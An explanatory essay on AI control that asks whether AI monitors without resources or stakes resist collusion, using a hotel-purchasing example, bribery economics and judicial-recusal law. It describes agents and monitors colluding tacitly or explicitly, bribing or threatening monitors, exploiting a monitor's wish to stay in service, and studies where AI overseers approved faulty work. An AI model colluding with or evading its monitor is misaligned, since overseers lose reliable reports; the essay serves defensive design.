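# Keeping AI monitors without resources or stakes to prevent collusion

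## What does it mean for an AI monitor to have no resources and no stake?

An AI monitor is an AI system that checks the work of another AI system and reports on it to a person or organisation. Monitors are used because AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a browser or an ordering account, can produce more work than people have time to read. If the monitor and the agent collude, whoever relies on the monitor gets favourable reports about bad work. One proposed defence is to give the monitor no resources and no stake in the task, so that it would own nothing, gain nothing when the task goes well, and share no reward with the agent.

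The idea resembles the old rule that judges should not hear cases in which they have a financial interest, and it is about as intuitive. It is also vaguer than it looks, because "no resources and no stake" covers several requirements, and a monitor can meet some without meeting others.

Suppose a hotel chain hands its buying to an AI agent, which gathers quotes, picks a supplier and drafts an order for bed linen or kitchen equipment. Before any order goes out, a second AI checks it against the quotes and the chain's purchasing rules (three quotes for anything above £5,000, approved suppliers only). It then either approves the order or passes it to the head of purchasing with an objection. The hotel chain is the principal, the party on whose behalf the monitor reports. The buying agent is the monitored agent, and the second AI is the monitor.

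Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) is a practical example of an AI monitor that had a stake in what it oversaw. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and its partner Andon Labs had an AI agent called Claudius run small shops in Anthropic's offices. In the second phase, they added an AI "CEO", Seymour Cash, which had to approve all of Claudius's financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash granted Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Cash had a stake because it was working towards a revenue target of $15,000 for the quarter, but that doesn't settle whether its leniency counts as collusion.

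### Collusion, honest error and deception

Collusion here means the monitor and the monitored agent acting together against the principal's rules. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) borrow from economics the distinction between explicit collusion, which relies on messages or agreements, and tacit collusion, in which each party observes the other's moves and matches them. Either could happen at the hotel chain. The buying agent might write in an order's comment field that it will keep the monitor's queue short if the monitor stops asking about missing quotes. Or the agent might skip the third quote once without sending any message, the monitor might let it pass, and after two hundred orders the rule is no longer enforced.

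A monitor can also approve a bad order without colluding with anything. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a football referee who believes the linesmen are trustworthy and is rewarded after the match for every call that an infallible video review finds correct. The referee's best policy is always to follow the linesmen, so some calls will be wrong even though the referee is honest. In the office shops, Claudius and Cash were both ready to fix a January price for a large quantity of onions until a member of staff told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. That looks like shared ignorance. The two ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic notes that Cash had many of Claudius's blind spots. A verdict can also be wrong because of how the check was arranged. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) presents evidence that when AI judges evaluate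 systems of several agents, their judgments can reflect the set-up, including what the judge sees besides the answer.

Deception is a separate problem because it can work even when the monitor's incentives are sound. If the buying agent attaches forged quotes, a monitor that reads them carefully and applies the rules faithfully will approve the order, and its report will be false.

In all of these cases, the head of purchasing receives an approved order that the monitor should have stopped. The cases differ in how the monitor's verdict relates to the evidence it had. A colluding monitor had grounds to object and kept quiet. Taking away its stake might change that, but it wouldn't help a monitor that didn't know the relevant statute or was fooled by a good forgery.

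### Four conditions

Why would removing the stake help at all? Motwani and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, give a small formal account that makes the reasoning visible. They split an agent's objective $J$ into a primary goal $g$, such as the value of an investment portfolio, and side conditions $h$, such as not committing fraud. They then compare three ways for a group of agents to behave: normally ($f$), colluding openly ($f_c$) and colluding in secret ($f_{sc}$). Collusion of either sort serves the primary goal better than normal behaviour does,

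$$g(f_{sc}) = g(f_c) > g(f),$$

and in the case that worries them the overall ranking is

$$J(f_{sc}) > J(f) > J(f_c).$$

Open and secret collusion do equally well on $g$, so the difference between them must come from $h$, which penalises only open collusion. Optimising a badly specified objective can lead agents to collude secretly even if they don't intend to deceive.

Put the hotel chain into this. Let both systems score points when rooms are fully stocked and lose points when an inspector catches a broken rule. Quietly dropping the third quote may then be the best-scoring joint habit. Now delete $g$ from the monitor's objective. The monitor no longer scores higher under $f_{sc}$ than under $f$, and its reason to go along disappears. That is the whole attraction of the proposal. The trouble is that the buying agent still has $g$, and anything it can do for the monitor puts a gain back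 on the monitor's side. Shutting out such gains takes four separate conditions:

1. The monitor can hold nothing: no money, computing credit, access rights or lasting memory that it could keep, spend or pass on.
2. It gains nothing from the success of the task.
3. It shares no reward with the monitored agent.
4. It gains nothing from giving one verdict over another.

A monitor can gain from an outcome in two ways. The outcome may raise its training reward, the score a developer uses to adjust a model's behaviour during training, or it may serve whatever goals that training has left in the model. The developer sets the training reward and can inspect it, but has to infer the goals.

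Each condition can fail while the others hold. Suppose the hotel monitor meets every condition except that it has an account of computing credits that roll over from month to month. The buying agent can then add credits to that account. Now suppose the monitor has no account but is rewarded in training when hotels rarely run out of linen, while the buying agent's training reward depends only on price. The two systems share no reward and the monitor earns nothing for the verdict itself, but it still has a reason to approve an urgent order with a single quote, because rejecting the order could leave the hotel short of linen.

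A monitor can share a reward with the agent it watches without having any stake in the task. For example, the chain might give both systems a joint score for complete and tidy paperwork, regardless of what the order is worth or what the monitor decides about it. The buying agent could then raise or lower the monitor's score by filling in the forms well or badly, which would give it leverage over the monitor.

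Finally, a monitor that holds nothing, shares nothing and has no interest in linen may still earn a point for each approval because someone wanted a fast queue. A point for each fault it reports would bias the verdict the other way and break the same condition. *Both eyes open* (2023), which discusses private regulators of AI companies, warns that bounties of this kind may give regulators reason to fake or exaggerate claims that a company is unsafe. A reputation system can have the same effect if the regulators who report the most trouble get good ratings that bring them future work. The hotel monitor would have this incentive if the chain renewed whichever monitor had reported the most faults.

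The condition on verdicts can be read strictly or loosely. Suppose the chain gives the monitor a point for every verdict that a later human check confirms. Before opening an order, the monitor has no preference between approving and rejecting. After reading it, the monitor prefers the verdict it thinks is correct, because that verdict is more likely to earn the point. This preference counts as a stake on the strict reading but not on the loose one, which rules out only a preference held regardless of the facts. The choice of reading matters because a monitor with no reason to prefer a true report to a false one also has no reason to read the order properly.

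### What a monitor has to hold

A monitor cannot work with literally no resources. The hotel monitor needs computing time to read an order and access to the quotes behind it. Such an allowance becomes a troublesome resource if the monitor can keep what it does not use, pass it to another system or trade it, or if the monitored agent can increase it. By this test, ten minutes of computing per order is harmless if unused time expires when the monitor submits its verdict, but not if it rolls over as credit. The monitor needs permission to read the quotes, but permission to edit the list of approved suppliers would be a problem because a supplier would pay for it.

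Memory is harder to rule out, because the monitor may need to see last year's orders to notice that one supplier always wins. But a lasting private memory also lets the monitor act in June on a promise made in March. The chain could keep the log itself and show the monitor the relevant part, which gives most of the benefit of memory.

How much access and power a monitor needs depends on what it has to detect. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a design in which a dedicated agent follows the messages among all the others, flags, cleans or blocks them, calls in human reviewers and keeps structured records. This gives the agent a lot of access and a fair amount of power. The justification is that an agent that sees only its own part of a conversation cannot detect collusion elsewhere in the system. Even the most limited monitor still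 gives a verdict, and the monitored agent would want to bargain for a favorable one. Keeping monitors without resources or stakes can only restrict what they can accept in return.

### Owning little and wanting nothing

Aristotle, in the *Politics*, complains about the ephors of Sparta, five officials with independent control of much important business. Sparta chose them from among all the people, so the post often went to men who were not well off. Their lack of money didn't protect them from corruption; it made them easy to bribe, because they could still acquire more.

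A monitor with a zero balance and a working account can still receive payment, so the condition that it hold no resources must also rule out acquiring them. Even then, the monitor may still have goals. If training has left the hotel monitor with a preference, perhaps for speedy deliveries or for its own model staying in service, the buying agent can offer to act on that preference without transferring anything to the monitor. A bribe fails only when the offer is worth less to the monitor than what it risks by accepting, and a monitor that owns nothing has little to lose.

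### Where the proposal comes from

The proposal has no single author. Idowu and colleagues state it most clearly, in one sentence of a paper that goes through the ways people fight cartels and corruption and looks for an AI counterpart to each. For market regulators and surveillance teams, the counterpart is a dedicated overseer agent. Overseers, they write, "have no stake in the primary reward", and developers optimise them to detect suspicious coordination.

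This covers fewer of the four conditions than it first seems to. The overseer has no stake in the task and presumably shares no reward with the agents doing it, but the sentence doesn't specify what resources it may hold. An overseer optimised for finding coordination may well also have a stake in finding some. Idowu and colleagues do not object to such stakes in general, since they also propose "shadow agents" that stay outside the task and earn rewards only by detecting collusion, and whistleblowers inside the task that collect a bounty for each verified report.

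Idowu and colleagues cite Schroeder de Witt's *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) for the claim that overseers have no stake, but that paper doesn't contain it. Schroeder de Witt observes that many safety proposals use overseer agents to monitor and judge other agents, then warns that these overseers can become targets for manipulation and "are not inherently robust". Schroeder de Witt's closest remark about stakes is that designers can improve security by shaping the environment in which agents interact, including how their rewards align. The claim therefore seems to be Idowu and colleagues' own addition. They offer it as a description of overseers in a paper they call primarily conceptual, and they too recognize the danger that working agents will corrupt the oversight system.

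Part of the idea's appeal probably comes from the older and better established principle of separating the people who check work from the people who do it. Idowu and colleagues mention the construction industry's probity advisers, outsiders who sit in on procurement meetings and bid evaluations solely to observe conduct. They want a similar separation inside AI developers, so that the team tuning agents for performance does not also set the thresholds for detecting collusion. A monitor can be separate without being disinterested, though the two are easy to confuse. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* argues for separate monitors on the grounds of lower cost, even protection and a view of the whole system, but a monitor could offer all of that while sharing a bonus with the agents it watches.

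### Three rival answers

Removing the stake has two competitors, and the evidence has to decide among the three.

An alternative is to give the monitor a stake in being accurate. *Safety Cases* (2024), a study of how developers could justify the claim that an advanced AI system is safe, argues that people trust human regulators mainly because of their incentives, and less because of their goals or values. AI systems might also bribe or threaten regulators, so it proposes designing AI advisers that have more to lose from collusion than to gain, and training them towards goals uncorrelated with those of the systems they evaluate. This is hard to combine with keeping monitors without resources, because a monitor needs to have something it could lose. It may also fail for strongly superhuman systems, which might evade any incentives that developers impose. Paying monitors for the faults they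 find is a similar approach, with the added risk that they invent faults.

The other alternative is to look beyond incentives. *PROVE* (2026) treats collusion as the central failure of peer verification, in which AI agents check each other's work, and trains the overseer directly against it. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) suggests that incentives only partly explain collusion. Its agents began accepting unverified work when a reward favoured acceptance and a rule was impossible for them to satisfy. They continued after the reward had gone and a new partner had arrived. Learning that complete raw logs were available led them to read the logs, and they then accepted faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. Cahyono concludes that overseers should watch behaviour as well as incentives.

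Seymour Cash is anecdotal evidence for the same point. Cash had a revenue target, and refunds and store credits gave away revenue, so its stake should have made it strict about them. Anthropic suspects that many of the shop's problems came from the models' training to be helpful, which led them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice.

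## When does a bribe to a monitor fail?

Economists have modelled the bribery of supervisors since the 1980s. In the classic model, the supervisor starts with no stake in what she reports, and whether she stays honest depends on whether the person she watches can secretly reward her.

### A supervisor on a fixed salary

Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, describes an organisation with three levels. An agent at the bottom does the productive work and would rather work less hard. A principal at the top pays for the work but sees only a rough outcome. A supervisor in the middle produces nothing, but observes something about the agent's effort that the principal can't and reports on it.

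In Tirole's example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty. The principal sees only that the parts arrive, because their quality becomes known too late to affect anyone's pay. A production engineer tests a sample, so she has a fair idea of how many are faulty, but she can forge the evidence and report fewer.

Suppose first that everybody can see every payment. The principal can then pay the supervisor a fixed salary, whatever she reports and however the work turns out. She has no incentive to lie, and since she dislikes risk, she will accept a lower salary because it is guaranteed. The principal learns everything she knows and can dock the worker's pay for faults as if he had tested the parts himself. This supervisor is almost the same as the proposed monitor, except that she can hold money.

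Tirole then allows hidden transfers between the worker and the supervisor. The worker loses pay for each reported fault, so he will give up part of that pay for a clean report, and her salary gives her no reason to refuse. Rewarding her for reporting faults doesn't help in this example, because the pair can choose the report that brings them the most money in total and split it. The principal, who could learn everything by paying a salary when there were no transfers, now learns nothing however much the supervisor is paid, and would do better not to hire one.

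The example is extreme because the principal has nothing to check the report against. If he can see a result that depends on quality, he can tie the supervisor's pay to it. If that result is money and the supervisor doesn't mind risk, he can even take a fixed sum and leave her the rest of the profit or loss. She then has no reason to cover for anyone, but only because she holds the entire stake.

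Hidden transfers need not be money, and Tirole expects most are not. As evidence that such coalitions exist, he cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a Paris accounting agency and the French tobacco monopoly. Crozier found that foremen usually sided with their workers, and that it was very hard to get the foremen to share information about the shops.

In Tirole's 1986 version, the supervisor sometimes finds hard proof of what the agent is hiding and sometimes finds nothing. She can't invent proof, but she can suppress it by claiming she found none. Laffont's *Collusion et information asymétrique* (1997) reduces the result to one inequality. The principal has to pay the supervisor more for producing the proof than the largest bribe the agent would offer for hiding it, after allowing for what the two lose in arranging an illicit deal.

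Several assumptions keep the model simple. The agent knows when the supervisor has caught him, so both know she could take a bribe to hide what she found. The two can rely on each other to keep an illegal bargain. The principal can't impose unlimited penalties on the supervisor, because otherwise he could cheaply keep her honest by threatening to ruin her.

The principal controls some of the conditions for a bribe between AI systems. The hotel chain can keep its buying agent from learning what the monitor has noticed, although the agent could still offer in advance to pay for every approval. It is less clear whether two AI systems can rely on each other's promises. The buying agent sees at once whether its order went out, so it can wait for the approval before paying, but then the monitor has to trust it to pay.

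### The bribe condition

A simple version of the inequality makes it easier to see what removing the stake does. Let an unreported fault be worth $G$ to the monitored agent, which will therefore pay at most $G$ to keep it quiet. Only a share $k$ of any payment reaches the monitor, because secrecy has costs. The monitor values each unit it receives at $v$. A false report costs the monitor $L$, which might be lost reward, the risk of replacement or damage to some goal it has. The largest possible bribe is worth $vkG$ to the monitor, so a bribe can work only if

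$$v\,k\,G \ge L.$$

When $G = 100$, $k = 0.5$ and $v = 1$, the best offer is worth 50 to the monitor. If the monitor loses 30 by making a false report, the agent can bribe it with any payment between 60 and 100. If the monitor loses 60, the agent would have to pay 120 to hide a fault worth 100, so the bribe fails.

Laffont draws three remedies from his inequality. The principal can reward the supervisor for honest reports, which raises $L$; make collusion harder to arrange, which lowers $k$; or reduce what the agent stands to gain, which lowers $G$. Giving an AI monitor no account is an example of the second. Laffont notes that a regulator who fears collusion should give firms weaker incentives to cut costs, because a firm that keeps more of its savings will pay more to stop a supervisor from revealing how low its costs are. The hotel chain could similarly give its buying agent fewer points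 for each pound saved, so that the agent gains less by skipping the third quote.

None of Laffont's remedies lowers $v$. Economists write about people and assume they want money. The idea of a monitor that values nothing the agent could offer is the part of the proposal specific to machines.

### A monitor with nothing to lose

If the developer succeeds, so that $v = 0$ while $L$ stays positive, no bribe works, however large $G$ is. Such a monitor also has no reason to extort an innocent party by threatening a false accusation.

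The trouble is that the measures that push $v$ towards zero tend to push $L$ there too. The principal can't fine a monitor that holds nothing, and replacement is no punishment for a monitor that doesn't mind being replaced. With $G = 100$ and $k = 0.5$ as before, the possibilities are these:

| Value the monitor puts on each unit ($v$) | Cost of a false report ($L$) | Worth of the best bribe ($vkG$) | Payment needed |
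|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 50 | 60 |
| 1 | 60 | 50 | 120, more than the agent will pay |
| 0 | 30 | 0 | no payment is enough |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.5 | any amount above zero |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | the condition gives no answer |

If the monitor loses nothing by filing a false report ($L = 0$) and cares even slightly about what the agent offers ($v > 0$), any bribe works. If $v$ and $L$ are both zero, the monitor has no reason either to lie or to tell the truth, so its honesty depends on the habits of response left by its training.

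Economic models usually settle such ties by assumption. Tirole assumes that a supervisor on a fixed salary tells the truth, though she gains nothing by it, and he takes her monitoring effort as given. Ortner and Chassang (2016), in *Making Corruption Harder*, assume that a monitor who is indifferent between taking and refusing a bribe refuses it. This assumption is harmless when the principal can break the tie by paying slightly more, but a design that consists only of removing the monitor's stakes depends on it entirely.

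A monitor close to indifference isn't much safer, because the amount that has to reach it is $L/v$, and two tiny numbers can have any ratio. With $L = 0.001$ and $v = 0.00001$, the agent must get 100 units to the monitor, which means paying 200 at $k = 0.5$. If the two values were swapped, a payment of 0.02 would be enough. A developer could call both monitors practically free of stakes, and tests that measured $L$ or $v$ only roughly wouldn't tell them apart.

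The value of $v$ also depends on what the agent offers, since a monitor that puts no value on computing credit may still value prompt deliveries. Some favours are worth far more to the monitor than the agent gives up to provide them. If the agent loses 2 by rushing an order and the monitor gains 60, the ceiling of $G$ hardly matters.

Low values of $v$ and $k$ are much more useful when $L$ is clearly above zero. For the chain to hold, the monitor must lose more than 50 by filing a false report when $v = 1$, but only more than 5 when $v = 0.1$. If $L$ is 20 and the developer estimates $v$ at 0.1 when it is really 0.3, the best bribe is worth 15 and still fails. But a loss that follows only from false reports gives the monitor a reason to prefer accurate ones, which is a stake on the strict reading of the four conditions.

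### Threats, favours and repeated dealings

So far the agent has been buying a false report. It could also frighten the monitor into one. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, analyse a game in which the agent pays the monitor nothing and threatens to retaliate if the principal intervenes. Let $R$ be the harm threatened, in the monitor's own terms, and let $p$ be the amount by which an honest report raises the chance of suffering it. A false report is then worthwhile if

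$$v\,k\,G + p\,R \ge L.$$

With $L = 60$ and a best bribe worth 50, adding a threat worth 10 makes up the difference. If the monitor has no account and $k = 0$, a threat worth 60 is enough without a bribe. Threats also require few resources from the agent, because it doesn't have to carry out a threat that works.

In this game the agent can't see the monitor's report, but it can see whether the principal intervenes. If the principal intervenes only after a complaint, every intervention reveals that the monitor complained. The agent can then threaten severe retaliation after any intervention, and because the threat keeps the monitor quiet, the agent never has to carry it out. Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that the principal has to make interventions less revealing by sometimes intervening when the monitor has reported nothing wrong.

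Suppose the principal investigates 80% of the agents whom monitors accuse and 20% of the others. A silent monitor still suffers retaliation a fifth of the time, so silence protects it less. The agent must also carry out its threat in a fifth of cases even when the monitor obeys, and doing so hurts the agent too. The drawback is that the principal investigates some blameless agents. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest starting with few investigations and plenty of deniability (say 20% of accused agents and 5% of others), and increasing both rates in proportion once monitors have begun to complain. They cite eBay's feedback scheme as a system that fear of retaliation made almost uninformative. An earlier analysis had found that 99.1% of its ratings were positive.

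At the hotel chain, a rejected order reveals the monitor's verdict immediately. The chain could hold back a random sample of approved orders for human review, so that a delay would no longer prove that the monitor had objected. The theory also requires an agent that can commit to retaliating. An AI agent might do this more reliably than a person if its training has made retaliation automatic, although nobody would train that deliberately. The monitor must also care about the harm. It has no money to lose, but if it prefers to stay in service, the agent could threaten it with a stream of complaints about slow approvals.

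Favours can be as hard to block as threats. Laffont describes work with Meleu on two agents who supervise each other, the economists' version of peer verification. If only one has something to hide, it must buy the other's silence and risk discovery. If both do, a brief agreement is enough, because each can offer its own silence in return and $k$ is close to 1. Better detection can then leave the principal worse off, because each agent is more likely to know something damaging about the other. Laffont and Meleu find that the principal may do better by ignoring one agent's reports, so that this agent has no silence to offer. Similarly, agents have no silence to offer a monitor that they don't check.

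An agent that deals with the monitor repeatedly can pay a bribe in instalments. Suppose a false report today costs the monitor 60, and the agent promises a small favour worth 10 on every later order. If there is a 90% chance after each order that the pair will meet again, the monitor can expect nine more orders, so the promise is worth 90 and covers the loss. If the chance is 50%, it can expect only one more, so the promise is worth 10 and the bribe fails. The agent has a reason to keep its word as long as it expects to need the monitor again. Tirole thinks organisations hire outside consultants and move civil servants between posts partly because long relationships help coalitions hold together.

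The hotel chain can imitate those rotations by starting a fresh monitor for each order, with no private memory of earlier orders. A promise of future favours would then be worth much less to a monitor that cares only about itself. Using fresh monitors would do less against a shared habit, because each new copy of a model starts with the same inclinations as the last. The agents in Cahyono's experiment kept accepting unverified work after a new partner arrived.

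### Colluders who don't know enough about each other

Tirole's model takes the cost of arranging a corrupt deal as given. Martimort and Laffont (1997), in *Collusion Under Asymmetric Information*, derive it from what the colluders don't know about each other. In Laffont's summary, a firm has two divisions that make complementary goods, and each knows its own costs but not the other's. A third party who knows neither division's costs proposes a side deal and enforces it for free. The only obstacle is that each division may lie about its costs to the other, just as it may to the head office. To get the truth from both, the side deal has to reward each for honesty, and those rewards reduce the gains from colluding.

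*Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (Laffont and Martimort, 1998) reports that collusion does not harm the principal if the agents' private information is unrelated and the principal can offer them different terms. *Robustly Collusion‐Proof Implementation* (Che and Kim, 2006) extends the result to a large class of cases with risk-neutral agents, including some in which their information is related.

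This doesn't carry over directly to monitors, because a monitor's information is about the agent and so is correlated by design with what the agent knows. Von Negenborn and Pollrich (2018) point out in *Sweet Lemons* that Che and Kim's results don't cover a coalition of two whose information is correlated. If the buying agent skipped a quote and knows that the monitor saw this, neither is hiding anything about the order from the other, and they only have to agree on the size of the bribe.

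Laffont and Martimort study correlated information using two people who each privately know whether they value a public project highly. When their valuations are weakly related, preventing collusion leaves the principal worse off. When their valuations are almost always the same, he can stop them from colluding by threatening to cancel the project if their reports differ, and he loses little because this rarely happens. This result holds only if neither person can prove their valuation to the other. According to Laffont, if they can share their information freely, a close relation between their valuations hurts the principal and forces him to accept severe distortions.

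That requirement may not hold for AI systems. Two agents with access to the same log can show each other the same evidence, and two copies of one model may be able to predict each other's reactions without communicating. But an AI agent can easily fabricate text, so its statements about its private instructions are weak evidence on their own. A developer who wants to rely on the two systems' ignorance of each other would have to create it deliberately, which is the approach two later papers take.

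### Keeping the monitor's incentives secret

Ortner and Chassang consider a factory that can dump waste, an inspector who sees whether it does, and an environmental agency that observes neither of them. If the inspector reports dumping, the factory pays a penalty. If she lies, the agency finds out with probability $q$ and she loses her wage $w$. Her expected loss from lying is $qw$, which is the $L$ of the bribe condition, so the factory has to offer more than that to bribe her.

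Suppose dumping saves the factory 50, the penalty is 100, and the agency catches half of all false reports. With a single known wage, the agency has to pay the inspector 100. A bribe then costs the factory 50, which is all it saved by dumping. The wage works by making dumping pointless, but the inspector can still be corrupted. Once the factory has dumped its waste, it would pay slightly more than 50 to avoid a penalty of 100, and she would accept. Hiring a second inspector to watch the same factory doesn't reduce the wage bill, since two inspectors on 50 each cost as much to bribe as one on 100.

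Suppose the agency instead pays half its inspectors 100 and the other half nothing, and tells only the inspectors who gets what. The factory then has two sensible bribes to choose from. A token bribe persuades only the unpaid inspectors, so the factory is penalized half the time and on average gains nothing from dumping. A bribe of 50 persuades almost all inspectors, but it also leaves the factory with no gain. Dumping is no more attractive than before, and the average wage has fallen from 100 to 50.

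More finely graded wages do better still. With $\pi$ for the gain from dumping and $P$ for the penalty, Ortner and Chassang show that the lowest average wage that deters it is

$$W^* = \frac{\pi}{q}\left[1 - \frac{P-\pi}{\pi}\,\ln\frac{P}{P-\pi}\right],$$

which comes to about 31 in the example. In this cheapest scheme, half the inspectors still earn nothing and would lose nothing by lying. They are safe to employ because the factory can't tell them from the well-paid ones. By the same logic, a principal could run many AI monitors without any stake, provided that some had a great deal to lose and the monitored agent couldn't work out which.

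The saving from secret random wages is less certain when inspectors already differ in ways the factory can't see. Ortner and Chassang let inspectors vary in their reluctance to take a bribe, which could come from conscience or fear. If weak reluctance is more common than strong reluctance, secret random wages help. If strong reluctance is more common, the agency should pay everyone the same, because random wages create some poorly paid inspectors who would accept a bribe that most would have refused. Copies of one AI model would presumably be about equally reluctant, and the monitored agent could discover how reluctant by trial, so there might be little hidden variation for random incentives to undermine.

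In a later version, Ortner and Chassang (2017) identify two assumptions as critical. The principal must be able to commit to the distribution of incentives, and the monitor must be unable to prove her own incentives to the agent. Her word alone isn't proof, because every monitor would like to seem well paid and collect a larger bribe. A developer can easily commit to a lottery in software and show the result only to the monitor. Preventing proof is harder, because a shared log, or any other record the monitored agent can open, would reveal the result.

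In the 2016 version, Ortner and Chassang note that the agency could vary the chance of a recheck instead of the inspector's pay, since wages and scrutiny have the same effect on the inspector's choice. They think people would see this as fairer because it doesn't change an honest inspector's income. The hotel chain could tell its monitor privately that a person will certainly review one order and probably won't review the next. The buying agent wouldn't see either message, so it wouldn't know how large a bribe to offer. The monitor would still have to care about being found wrong.

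It is hard to judge whether such a scheme works, because a fall in reported faults might mean fewer faults or more bribes. *Making corruption harder* (2018), the journal version, gives a rule for small changes to an existing scheme: a change is an improvement if, all else equal, it goes with more reports of crime. The principal can estimate this by comparing unverified reports from monitors whose incentives already differ. The hotel chain would compare objections to similar orders under different chances of review, then shift towards the mixture that would have produced more objections.

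Von Negenborn and Pollrich go further and let the principal control the rewards of both parties. Their scheme randomises payments to the agent and the supervisor and reveals the draw only to the supervisor. The agent offering a bribe is then like a used-car buyer who doesn't know the car's quality when the seller does. Suppose a false report costs the supervisor an amount drawn uniformly between 0 and 100, and is always worth one and a half times that amount to the agent. If both knew the amount, they could always agree on a bribe. But only the supervisor knows it, so she accepts an offer of 60 only when her cost is below 60. Her cost then averages 30, so the agent pays 60 for a false report worth 45 on average. Any other positive bribe also loses the agent money on average, so the agent does best to offer nothing.

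Von Negenborn and Pollrich prove that, with a suitable design, the principal can achieve anything he could if the supervisor's information were public, and that on average he pays her nothing for it. This result is much stronger than Ortner and Chassang's, but it needs stronger assumptions. The principal must be able to communicate confidentially with the supervisor and make both parties' payments depend on the draw. The basic model also assumes that both parties are risk-neutral.

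A developer can meet the requirement of confidential communication more easily than an employer can, and it also sets both systems' scores during training. A system trained to maximise its average score is plausibly risk-neutral, provided it ends up caring about the score itself. After training, a promised payment matters only if the model still values it. The supervisor in *Sweet Lemons* cares only about her wage, so the mechanism cannot influence a monitor for which $v = 0$.

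## What do the rules that protect judges show?

Legal systems guard against bribery partly by barring judges from cases in which they have an interest, which is close to the proposal that AI monitors have no stakes. But they also give judges a secure salary and a post that is hard to lose, which is nearly the opposite of having no resources.

### No interest in the case

The leading American decision on judges with a stake in a case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927). During Prohibition, Ohio let village mayors try liquor offences from anywhere in their county without a jury. Mayor Pugh of North College Hill, a village of 1,104 people in a county of more than half a million, fined Tumey $100 for possessing alcohol in another village. Pugh also received $12 in costs, which he would not have received for an acquittal. Such costs brought him about $100 a month on top of his salary.

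Ohio's lawyers argued that fees like these were too small to influence a judge. The Court accepted that some mayors would ignore $12, but held that a procedure is unfair if it offers "a possible temptation to the average man as a judge". Tumey therefore didn't have to prove that Pugh was biased.

Pugh's fee was a problem because it depended on the verdict. Paying judges out of fines is an old practice, which the Court traced back to a statute of 1388. That statute gave English justices of the peace four shillings a day from a fund of fines, whether or not they convicted anyone. Pugh's fee was more like a point given to a monitor for each fault it reports.

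Pugh also had a stake in the village's finances. His court collected more than $20,000 in fines in under eight months, and the village spent part of its share on improvements and repairs. When a majority of voters signed a petition against the arrangement, he replied that he would keep the court going if the village needed the money. The Supreme Court counted this as a further reason to overturn the conviction. In a later case, *Ward v. Monroeville*, the fines went only to the town's general funds, but the mayor's responsibility for those funds was enough to invalidate a conviction. An AI monitor with no account and no bonus could have a similar stake if its training had left it caring about the hotel chain's budget.

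The U.S. Supreme Court's *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009) dealt with a favour done before the case reached the judge. A West Virginia jury had ordered Massey, a coal company, to pay Hugh Caperton and his companies $50 million. Before the appeal, Massey's chairman, Don Blankenship, spent $3 million to help Brent Benjamin win a seat on the court that would hear it, more than all of Benjamin's other supporters spent together. Benjamin won by fewer than 50,000 votes, refused three times to step aside, and twice joined a 3–2 majority that reversed the verdict.

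Nobody alleged that Blankenship and the judge had made a deal. Blankenship couldn't take the money back, so a purely self-interested judge would have had no reason to favor him, except perhaps the hope of more help at the next election. The Supreme Court still held by five votes to four that the risk of bias was too high, given the timing of the spending and its size relative to other spending in the campaign. Chief Justice John Roberts objected in dissent that the standard was too vague for judges to know when to withdraw.

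The bribe condition in the previous section has no term for gratitude. If a monitor has learned from its training to return favours, the buying agent could do it a favour in March without asking for anything, and benefit when the monitor returns it in June.

Congress set a clear, flat rule for shareholdings. Section 455 of title 28 of the U.S. Code disqualifies a federal judge who knows that he, his spouse or a minor child living with him has a financial interest in a party, "however small". The parties can't waive the rule, even if they all trust the judge. A single share disqualifies a judge, but *Ethics. To recuse or not?* describes an appeals court's decision that a judge who had lent money to two companies by buying their debentures did not have to withdraw. A judge may also invest in a mutual fund that owns the same shares, unless he helps to manage it. A judge with $50 at risk may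 therefore have to leave a case while one with far more at risk stays, but judges can apply the rule without assessing their own impartiality.

The section doesn't limit judges' wealth. They can own as many shares as they like if they leave cases involving those companies to other judges. A judge who discovers an interest after putting substantial time into a case can keep the case by selling the shares, if the outcome could not have substantially affected that interest.

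### Secure pay and tenure

English judges once generally served at the pleasure of the Crown, which could dismiss them for an unwelcome ruling. The *Act of Settlement* of 1701 provided that, after the next change of dynasty, judges would serve as long as they behaved well. Their salaries would be fixed, and Parliament could have them removed only through a formal request from both Houses.

Ireland offers a rough comparison, because its judges had no such protection from dismissal until 1782. According to the Ulster Historical Foundation's *Law and Order*, the Crown dismissed them freely under Queen Anne. Under the settled Hanoverian monarchy that followed, the lack of protection seems to have made little difference to their security. A formal rule would apparently have mattered most when somebody wanted to dismiss judges.

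Article III of the US Constitution gives federal judges tenure during good behaviour and a salary that Congress may not reduce while they serve. Alexander Hamilton defended the salary provision in *The Federalist 79* (1788), arguing that "a power over a man's subsistence amounts to a power over his will". He said judges can't be separate from the legislature if they depend on it for occasional grants. Several states had already promised their judges permanent salaries, but some legislatures had found ways around the wording.

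James Madison wanted to ban pay increases as well. According to *James Madison's Notes of the Constitutional Convention*, he worried that judges who hoped for a raise might become too obliging towards the legislature, perhaps while leading legislators had lawsuits before them. He suggested tying salaries to the price of wheat or something else of stable value. Gouverneur Morris answered that the style of living would change too, and that a busier court would deserve more pay. The states voted 6–2 to allow increases.

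The clause therefore blocks a threat to cut judges' pay but not a promise to raise it. Even the threat isn't fully blocked, because inflation can reduce what judges' pay is worth. The Heritage Foundation's *Judicial Compensation Clause* says that Congress blocked judges' cost-of-living adjustments in four years of the 1990s, and that a legal challenge failed.

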